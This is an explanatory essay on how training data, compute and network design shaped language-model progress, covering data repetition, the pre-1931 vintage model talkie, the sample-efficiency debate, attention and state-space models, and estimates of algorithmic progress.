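If text is scarce, a developer can train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 transformers to measure how useful repeated text is (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

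After about four passes the returns start to shrink. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula to the 4.5 billion tokens of 2005.

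| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 4 | 18 billion | 17 billion |
| 16 | 72 billion | 47 billion |
| 64 | 288 billion | 71 billion |

With 64 passes, a model would process almost as many tokens as GPT-3 did, but they would be worth less than a quarter of GPT-3's 300 billion. Further passes would add almost nothing, since the formula limits the total to 72 billion. Even the estimate in the last row is too high, because the formula leaves out overfitting. Some of the models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training.

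By repeating text, a developer can still use much more computation to make up for having less of it. For a collection of 100 million tokens, the best model to train in a single pass has about 7 million parameters and takes roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP, which is close to the computation behind Bengio's network. Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 passes, which took about 7,000 times the computation. A model can therefore learn much more from a collection of that size than a run like Bengio's could have extracted in 2003.

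In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied what a model could learn from a fixed text if computation were unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text and started with the usual method, making the model larger and repeating the text. Beyond a certain point, more of either made predictions worse. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

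Kim and colleagues improved on this with two old techniques. The first, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its text. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the models grew, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The researchers then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and combined their predictions. They estimate that an unlimited number of infinitely large models, combined this way, would reach a loss of 3.17. Reducing the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 lowers perplexity from about 43 to 24.

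The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit. The limit assumes infinitely many models, so a more reliable figure comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which the researchers trained and combined. The combination did as well as the usual method would with 750 million tokens, 3.75 times as much text. On three benchmarks of simple science and physical common sense, the best combination also beat the best model from the usual method by 9 per cent on average. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, not far below the size of English Gigaword.

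If a factor of 3.75 also held for the 4.5 billion tokens of 2005, they would be worth 17 billion. By Muennighoff's formula, 16 passes over 17 billion tokens are worth about 180 billion new ones, more than half of GPT-3's training text. This estimate is probably too high, since Kim and colleagues found that repeated text leads to overfitting in cases where the formula predicts further gains. The formula also predicts only the loss on similar text, and more computation can't teach a model facts that its training text doesn't contain.

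Bengio's team could not have done the computation in any case. To keep the same proportions as in Kim's experiment, they would have had to train five models with about 32 billion parameters each. Training them for 16 passes over the text would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP in total, more than ten million times the computation used to train Bengio's network.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

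The age of a collection may matter as well as its size. Researchers can test this with vintage models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. The largest as of April 2026 was talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth as much as GPT-3's.

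The collection is almost 60 times as large as the published English collections of 2005, although all of it was on paper by 1930. People had therefore written enough text for a model close to GPT-3's scale long before 2005, but researchers did not have a digital copy they could use.

For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions concerned things that did not exist in 1930, and removing them cut the gap roughly in half. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from errors in the scanned text and differences in the subjects it covers.

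They also gave both kinds of model HumanEval, the Python test written for Codex, with a few random Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though their scores rose slowly with training compute. All the vintage models' correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or slightly altered copies of an example.

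In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood the idea of an inverse. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, so it could also have found the right change to the example by luck.

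A model limited to the text of 2005 would have done much better on this test, because programmers had already published billions of tokens of code by then. Talkie is better evidence of what happens when a subject is missing entirely from the training text. Its general ability with language and numbers helped it only a little with programming.

Errors in its training text make talkie perform worse than a model trained on clean old text would. Every page had to go through optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of a page into text, and older versions of this software make many errors. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues report that, with equal computation, models trained on such scans achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised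 this to 70 per cent. Newer recognition software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Anyone scanning libraries to enlarge the collections of 2005 would also have had to deal with the older software's errors.

Leaks of later text have the opposite effect. Some documents carry the wrong date, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection by looking for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could still produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The current version can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A model trained without any later text would probably have done slightly worse on the knowledge tests.

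To see how quickly old text goes out of date, the researchers measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. The model gave lower probabilities to events after 1930 than to earlier ones. The effect was strongest for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. If text from 2005 goes out of date at a similar rate, a model trained on it would assign noticeably lower probabilities to the news of 2026 than to news from before 2005.

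The chat version of talkie is less purely historical. It learned to answer requests by training on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during later training. The comparisons with the modern twin do not depend on this version.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimated that their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. They also name three other vintage projects, Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis. A model with a 2005 cut-off would test more directly what a model could learn from the text of that year.

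### The dispute over sample efficiency

People learn to speak, read and reason from far less language than any of the larger models is trained on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (first published as *The sample efficiency black hole*), that this gap is a basic weakness of current AI. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. Patel estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference "close to a million fold". His figures give a ratio of 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for 100 trillion.

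In his view, AI has improved in recent years mainly because developers have trained models on more and better data, and it isn't clear that the models have become much better learners. He adds that models still learn less efficiently than people after pretraining. To teach a model one office skill, companies pay hundreds of specialists to write examples and grading rules, and the model may then attempt each practice task thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

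Patel argues that evolution did not do the pretraining for humans, because the genome is too small to store that much learned knowledge. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He accepts that evolution may have found a good way of learning, but that would be an advantage in sample efficiency and would not make it unfair to compare humans with models.

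Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which might raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading receive even less language than he estimated. This argument is weaker, because people who lack one sense still learn a great deal through the others. It shows that no single sense is essential, but not how much the senses contribute together.

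Larger models learn more from each token, so size might close the gap. Patel argues that it can't, using the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, with its separate terms for size, A/N^α, and text, B/D^β. When a developer divides computation between size and text in the best way, the size term is β/α times the text term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the text term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total loss. The text could then shrink by a factor of

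(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a factor of about 8.5. That is close to Patel's factor of 10, and both are far smaller than 50,000.

The formula describes one way of training, but Kim and colleagues showed that other ways use text better. They used 200 million tokens, the same amount that Patel allows for a human upbringing. By training five large models with many passes over the text, they made it as useful as 750 million tokens. This is real progress in sample efficiency, but almost all of the gap remains.

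Some critics accept Patel's numbers but reject the comparison. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c argues that the figure measures "the wrong loop", since pretraining takes huge resources to produce a model for later use. In the online discussion that crescit_eundo (2026) started about the essay, a commenter argues that the fair comparison with a person learning something new is in-context learning, where a trained model can pick up a task from a few examples or even one. The commenter says that models can learn new programming languages this way.

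Two of the experiments above count against that reply. BabyLM models had no reliable in-context learning after training on 100 million words, so the ability seems to depend on a large amount of text, at least with current methods. Talkie could use examples in its prompt, but when the subject was far from its training text, it did little more than make small changes to them. Learning a new programming language is much easier for a model that can already use dozens of others. However, Talkie is small by current standards, and its scores were still rising with scale.

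Patel himself doubts that poor sample efficiency will stop AI from being useful. A company has to train a model only once and can then use what it learned in billions of conversations, so even extremely wasteful training can be worthwhile. The collections of 2005 held over 20 times as much language as Patel's estimate for a whole childhood. They were therefore large enough for a person, but no known way of training a transformer comes close to using text that well.

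## Why one transformer can learn many tasks

Most of the experiments on training text kept the network's design fixed, so they cannot show what the transformer contributed. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer processes a whole training text at once and can use any earlier word directly. Newer recurrent networks learn most of the same tasks from the same text, though they are less reliable at finding details in a prompt. The transformer's advantages over an LSTM therefore don't fully explain why one model can translate, write programs and answer questions.

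### Attention, step by step

A transformer represents each word as a vector of numbers. Attention updates each word's vector with information from other words. In "Ann hurt herself", for example, attention can add information about Ann to the vector for "herself".

The network multiplies each word's vector by three tables of parameters to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the information a word needs, the key represents what kind of information the word has, and the value is the information itself. Nobody specifies what the individual numbers mean, because training sets the parameters. Vaswani and colleagues combine the three in one formula:

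Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, with one row per word, and d_k is the length of a key. QKᵀ gives a score for every query with every key. The softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the query for "herself" is (1, 2). To compare it with a key, the network multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the products.

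| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1) | 1×0 + 2×1 = 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (0, 1) |
| herself | (1, 0) | 1×1 + 2×0 = 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The weight for "Ann" is e^2.83 / (e^2.83 + e^1.41 + e^0.71), or 0.73. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.18 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.82, 0.27)

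This is close to Ann's value, (1, 0). The network uses the output to update the vector for "herself", which now carries information about Ann. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores of long vectors from growing so large that one word gets nearly all the weight, which would slow learning.

Vaswani's network ran eight of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel in each layer. Each head had its own parameters, so different heads could pick up different relations between words. A small feed-forward network then processed each position separately, expanding its 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reducing them back to 512. The full design used six such layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation.

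A language model must not use the word it is predicting, so the network sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Attention by itself ignores word order, so shuffling the earlier words would not change the result. Vaswani and colleagues therefore marked each word's position by adding a distinctive pattern of numbers to its vector.

Training gave Bengio's 2003 network a separate set of fixed parameters for each of the five preceding word positions. A transformer calculates new attention weights for each text from the content of its words, so the same parameters can link "herself" to a name two words or two hundred words earlier.

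### Two differences from an LSTM

An LSTM needs 1,000 steps in a row to read 1,000 words, while an attention layer needs a small, fixed number of steps for a text of any length.

This suits graphics chips, which need to use each parameter many times after fetching it. An LSTM can do so only by processing many texts at once, and memory limits how many. A transformer applies the same parameters to every word of every text in a batch. In Vaswani's experiments, a batch held about 25,000 tokens in each language, and eight GPUs processed it in 0.4 seconds. The smaller version of the model trained in 12 hours.

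The advantage applies to training and to reading a prompt. A transformer still generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

A transformer also shortens the path information takes between distant words. In an LSTM, information about the first word passes through nearly a thousand memory updates before it reaches the thousandth word, and each update can weaken or overwrite it. The corrections made during training travel back along the same path. In a transformer, attention connects the two words in one step. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make links between distant words easier to learn.

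Like transformers, convolutional networks process all positions in a text at once during training, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. But each convolutional layer combines a word only with its near neighbours, so the network needs several layers to connect distant words.

Attention provides shorter paths between distant words than recurrence does, but it needs more arithmetic on long texts. For a text of n words, each represented by a vector of d numbers, the arithmetic in a recurrent layer grows with n × d², and in an attention layer with n² × d. With 512 numbers per word, attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence for texts shorter than about 512 words, but roughly 200 times as much for a text of 100,000 words.

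### What a transformer can represent

People who call the transformer "general" may mean that it can represent many functions, that it can learn them from data, or that developers can use it for many tasks without redesigning it. The best-known theorems about transformers concern the functions they can represent.

In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that transformers can approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another of the same length. A function is continuous if small changes in the input never cause sudden jumps in the output. The main difficulty was that a word's output must be able to depend on its context, so that "I" can get a different output in "I am happy" than in "I am Bob". They showed that attention layers can give each word a number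 that depends on the whole sentence.

The theorem allows any number of layers, and one stage of its proof uses δ^(−d) + 1 layers, where δ is the precision and d is the length of each word's vector. With a precision of 0.1 and vectors of 512 numbers, that is more than 10^512 layers. The theorem therefore shows only that a suitable network exists, and the one in the proof is far too large to build.

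Older designs have similar guarantees. By 1991 mathematicians had proved that a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer program can. Their proof requires numbers of unlimited precision, as does a 2019 proof for transformers that Yun and colleagues cite. The ability to represent almost anything therefore does not distinguish the transformer from older designs.

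In one respect a transformer can represent less than a recurrent network. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the shell game as an example. A performer repeatedly swaps pairs of cups, and the player has to know where each cup ends up. A recurrent network can update its memory after every swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however many swaps there are. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer that answers immediately can track five cups through any number of swaps. A deep transformer can still handle a limited number.

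In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how much it helps a transformer to write intermediate steps before answering. In the shell game, the model could write down the order of the cups after each swap, using the text as a recurrent network uses its memory. It would then need only the latest order and the next swap to work out the following order, which a fixed number of layers can do.

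The benefit depends on the number of intermediate tokens compared with the length of the input, n:

- About log n tokens, or ten for an input of 1,000, add little.
- A number proportional to n is enough to track the cups, or anything else with a fixed set of states.
- About n² tokens are enough to decide whether one place can be reached from another in a map of one-way streets.
- With any polynomial number (n³, n⁴ and so on), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

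These proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. Writing n³ tokens would also usually take far too much computation. Still, the proofs help explain why reasoning models do better when they work through a problem at length.

Even if such solutions exist, training may not find them. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) argues that whether a model can learn a solution matters far more than whether one exists. The case for the transformer therefore depends on what it learns in practice.

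### Recall and copying

Attention helps most clearly when a model needs to find and repeat something from earlier in the text. If a story introduces "Captain Anna Ridley" and a later sentence begins "Captain Anna", the next word is probably "Ridley". A model that no longer had access to the earlier name couldn't work this out from general knowledge of English.

*Zoology* (2023) compared 17 models that used either attention or gated convolutions, which combine earlier words without attention. The best gated-convolution models were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than the attention models, and recall of this kind accounted for 82 per cent of the gap. On a test of pure recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

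Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied the simplest case, copying a random string. They proved that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings. At each step, it takes the last few characters it has written, finds where they appear in the original string, and writes the character that follows them there. This is much like an n-gram model that takes its counts from the prompt instead of the training text.

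A network with a fixed memory cannot copy a random string that contains more information than the memory can hold. This limit is high, however. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They therefore also tested what networks learn, using random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent network. An LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but did not learn to copy strings of 300 letters.

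Lack of memory cannot explain the LSTM's failure. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so 300 letters would fit into about 45 numbers of 32 bits, and an LSTM of this size normally stores thousands of such numbers. The LSTM could have represented the solution but did not learn it. It was also at a disadvantage because it had 40 million parameters, compared with the transformers' 160 million. Jelassi and colleagues could not get larger LSTMs to train.

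In another test, all the models were trained to copy strings of up to 50 characters and then given longer ones. The recurrent networks' accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' fell gradually. The transformers had apparently learned a procedure that works at many lengths.

### Learning from the prompt

OpenAI's 2020 tests of GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got about 34 per cent of three-digit additions right with only an instruction, and about 80 per cent when the prompt also contained solved examples, even though its parameters did not change. GPT-3 could hardly have learned addition from a few dozen sums, so the examples probably helped it apply a skill it had learned in pretraining. This was still very useful, because users could set a new task by describing it instead of training a new model.

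In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism called the induction head. It uses two attention heads in different layers. The first head marks each position with the word before it, so in "Anna Ridley", "Ridley" is marked with "Anna". When "Anna" appears again, the second head finds the position with that mark and raises the probability that "Ridley" comes next.

Exact matching can't complete a prompt such as "sea: mer, dog: chien, cat:", because "cat" has not appeared before. The model has to use the pattern that each word after a colon is the French for the word before it. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that match by meaning or role. The researchers could test the mechanism directly in small models, but their evidence for large ones was mostly indirect.

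Another explanation is that in-context learning resembles training. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can use the examples in a prompt to adjust its predictions, much as if a training step had changed its parameters. They studied simple numerical problems, so it is unclear how far the result applies to translation or programming.

Recurrent networks can also learn from a prompt, but Merrill and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers did this better than purely recurrent networks, probably because they were better at recall. In-context learning in modern chatbots therefore seems to depend partly on attention. It also seems to depend on training with enough text, since models trained on 100 million words do not develop it reliably.

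### Images, sound and actions

The transformer needed little redesign for new tasks. Vaswani and colleagues built it for translation but also trained it to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, which in 2005 was done by specialised programs. The transformer did this well even with limited training data.

To use a transformer on something other than text, a developer mainly has to turn the input into a series of vectors. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each square like a word. It was less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A transformer is more flexible but has to learn this,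 so it needs more training data to match them.

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) handles speech in a similar way. It splits a recording into short slices of sound and writes out the words. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of parameters to play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It showed more breadth than skill, reaching at least half of an expert's score on over 450 of 604 tasks.

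Other designs have also worked in several fields. Speech recognisers used LSTMs for years, and the OpenAI program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 had an LSTM at its core. The transformer's advantage here is one of degree, but it is useful because improvements in chips and software for one use carry over to the others.

### The case for text and scale

A competing explanation is that a transformer can learn many tasks mainly because it is trained to predict the next token in varied text. Such text contains examples of many tasks, so a model has to learn something about all of them to predict it well. For example, a model can learn about translation from a page that quotes a French sentence and then translates it. On this view, the network only has to be flexible enough to learn from the text and efficient enough to train at scale.

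There are good reasons to think that training explains much of why one model can learn many tasks. When one model replaced separate programs for each task, the training task changed as well as the design. GPT-3 and Codex shared the transformer design, but only Codex, which was trained on code, could program well. Google's n-gram models are weak evidence against this view, because they could use only four words of context.

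If the rival explanation is right, a different design that predicts text equally well should be equally good at other tasks. Until recently this was hard to test, because large LSTMs were too slow and difficult to train. State-space models and other linear recurrent networks have made the test possible.

### State-space models

A linear recurrent network carries a memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but updates it with a simpler rule. For a memory m of a single number, the rule is:

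m₂ = a₂ × m₁ + b₂

The numbers a and b depend only on the current token. Since m₁ is itself a₁ × m₀ + b₁, two steps combine into one of the same form:

m₂ = (a₂ × a₁) × m₀ + (a₂ × b₁ + b₂)

Processors can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 1,024 steps take only ten rounds. An LSTM's steps can't be combined this way because it passes its memory through a nonlinear function at every step. Computer scientists already knew this method in the 1980s, so researchers in 2005 could in principle have built a recurrent network that trains in parallel.

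Mamba is the best-known state-space model. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, borrows queries, keys and values from attention but adds them all into one table of fixed size, S:

S_t = α S_(t−1) + β (v − α S_(t−1) k) kᵀ

The factor α makes the old contents fade. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new value v and what the table already returns for the key k, so the network writes only a correction, with strength β. The network reads from the table by multiplying S by a query. In the model that Merrill and colleagues built, this memory takes up about one megabyte per layer, however long the text is. A standard attention layer would need about 500 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

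Merrill and colleagues trained several designs on the same text with the same settings. The table gives each design's average error, in bits per byte, on texts about mathematics, programming and general questions.

| Design | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Mamba2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.677 |
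| Gated DeltaNet with attention in every fourth layer | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.669 |

Gated DeltaNet, which uses no attention, predicted text slightly better than the transformer at every size. The parameter counts differ slightly between designs, so the small gap at one billion parameters may not mean much. But a transformer is clearly not necessary for good predictions. The choice of recurrent design also matters, since Mamba2 fell behind at the largest size.

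Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three families of linear recurrent networks at up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. On an average of 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, the 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 66.9 and the recurrent models scored between 67.3 and 68.0. For these abilities, the results strongly support the rival explanation.

On a simple test of recall, however, transformers did much better than recurrent models. Allen-Zhu put a person's year of birth into a prompt, added unrelated text and asked for the year. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers were right at least 99.5 per cent of the time and the recurrent models 72 to 98 per cent. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model did better than 73 per cent, although all of them had trained on longer texts. Jelassi and colleagues had found the same pattern in older models.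 Mamba predicted ordinary text better than a transformer of similar size but was much worse at looking up a number in a phone book in its prompt.

Two models can predict text equally well overall and still differ in ability, because a measure such as perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens don't require a model to find one detail in a long prompt. Finding such details matters a great deal to someone who gives the model a contract or a large program to work on.

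Attention does not solve everything either. Allen-Zhu also gave the models three people's years of birth, told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other model reliably beat guessing. Allen-Zhu recommends putting examples of such reasoning into the training text early, so the rival explanation, that the main problem is the text, may be right here.

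The standard transformer can also be improved. Allen-Zhu added direct connections from each token to the three before it, which increased the number of parameters by less than 0.2 per cent. At 8 billion parameters, the altered transformer matched the original's score on the knowledge test MMLU after training on about 28 per cent fewer tokens. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, chance variation between runs had hidden most differences between designs, including the effect of these connections. Those experiments also used different training text, so their smaller scale may not fully explain why the effect was hidden. A small experiment that finds no difference between two designs is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

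### Hybrid models

Many developers now combine the two approaches, using recurrent layers for most of the network and attention for the rest. Merrill and colleagues tested the combination on short programs. In one task, the model had to follow a series of swaps between five variables, as in the shell game. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, and the hybrid stayed almost perfect. In another task, the model had to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer and the hybrid were almost perfect, but Gated DeltaNet was right only 68 per cent of the time when the list had 128 entries. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When a task required both skills, only the hybrid did well.

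Merrill and colleagues then trained Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, to compare with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. Three quarters of the hybrid's layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. It reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On a benchmark of tasks with prompts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method for handling long texts. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was slightly worse at programming and at answering general questions, but it caught up after further training. The exact savings are uncertain because this is only one pair of large runs, and their settings differed slightly.

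The reason for the hybrid's advantage is also uncertain. Merrill and colleagues argue that it learns faster because it can represent more kinds of computation. But Gated DeltaNet predicted ordinary text about as well without the feature that helps it follow swaps, and they acknowledge that this result may conflict with their theory.

Other hybrids are much larger. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes one with hundreds of billions of parameters and one attention layer for every seven linear ones. Merrill and colleagues list several others, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) explains that the recurrent layers usually track a changing situation with little compute, while the attention layers retrieve exact details that a fixed memory would lose. According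 to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), earlier work traced the hybrids' better retrieval to a few attention heads.

These results support the rival explanation for most of what a language model learns, but attention still seems necessary for reliable recall, at least in part of the network. The results don't show that researchers in 2005 could have achieved the same with an LSTM. Modern linear networks can train in parallel, use keys and values as attention does, and usually keep the transformer's feed-forward layers. The LSTM has none of these features, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes its disadvantage against the transformer as growing with scale.

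## How much of the progress came from compute, data and design

Between 2012 and 2023, extra compute improved language models more than better methods did. The most valuable new method was the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In small experiments, an LSTM needed 8 to 29 times as much compute to match a transformer. With the compute used for a typical notable model of 2023, the gap may have been several hundredfold. Since 2019, when the leading models were already transformers, better training text seems to have helped small models more than further design changes have.

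### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare these causes by converting each into an amount of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs 8 × 10^15 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a transformer needs 10^15, the transformer's gain is 8.

Gains from independent methods multiply. If the developer also switches to a better text collection with a gain of 2, the total gain should be 16. If the developer then uses 1,000 times as much compute, the model should be as good as one trained by the old methods with 16,000 times the original compute. Researchers can split the credit by counting doublings. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings and a factor of 16 is four, so compute would get 10/14 of the credit, or about 71 per cent.

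This bookkeeping works only if a method's gain is the same at every budget, and the transformer's gain does not seem to be.

### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they knew the size, the amount of training text, the date and the perplexity on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. They took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and made both terms shrink with time, t, in years:

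L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

The loss equation leaves out the constant E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. If b is greater than zero, a later model has a lower loss with the same amount of text, as if it had trained on more. This equivalent amount of text grows at b/β a year. The equivalent model size grows at a/α a year, and the two rates add up to the yearly growth in the compute-equivalent gain.

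The fit implies that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved about every eight months. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, a figure that later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023.

That total is very sensitive to the rate. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 7.5 months, it falls 22,000-fold over nine years. Halving every eight months would give a 12,000-fold fall, and halving every 22 months only a 30-fold one. No models in the data show even a 10,000-fold gain. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one's perplexity, they found that the compute needed had halved every 12 to 17 months.

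They estimated that compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Measured in doublings, compute accounts for 58 per cent of the progress and better methods for 42 per cent. For particular pairs of models, they also used Shapley values to divide the fall in perplexity among its causes. A Shapley value averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have been added.

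| Older model | Newer model | Larger size | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

The last column combines the effects of better designs and better text, because the formula does not separate them. The formula also assumes steady progress, so the 18 per cent in the middle row reflects two average years of progress, whatever actually changed between that pair, and does not measure the effect of the transformer.

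Ho and colleagues measured the transformer's effect by adding a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. They estimated a gain of 9.6 (90 per cent interval 4.3 to 34.5) and suspect that tests on longer passages would show a larger one. They also cite a 2020 study in which a transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system at translating English into French after training with 61 times less compute.

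### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that the quality of their methods may affect how much text they use.

Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text. Their methods account for part of their models' low loss, but the fit attributes that part to the text. It then overestimates β, the benefit of more text, and underestimates b/β, the yearly progress. The error is reversed if laboratories with better methods use less text because they need less to beat their rivals.

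Whitfill tested the size of the effect on artificial data in which the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between good methods and large amounts of text was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much variation between laboratories Whitfill assumed.

There is some evidence that the real estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues found a β of about 0.04, while a reanalysis of Hoffmann's controlled experiments gives about 0.37. If β is nine times too small, the yearly rate, b/β, is about nine times too large. Because this rate compounds, making it nine times lower would reduce the total gain over nine years from 22,000 to its ninth root, or about 3.

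That is probably too low, because controlled experiments show a larger gain from the transformer alone. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate because the two studies differ in many other ways. Anson Ho, a lead author on the original estimate, still describes the objection as potentially devastating in an Epoch AI newsletter.

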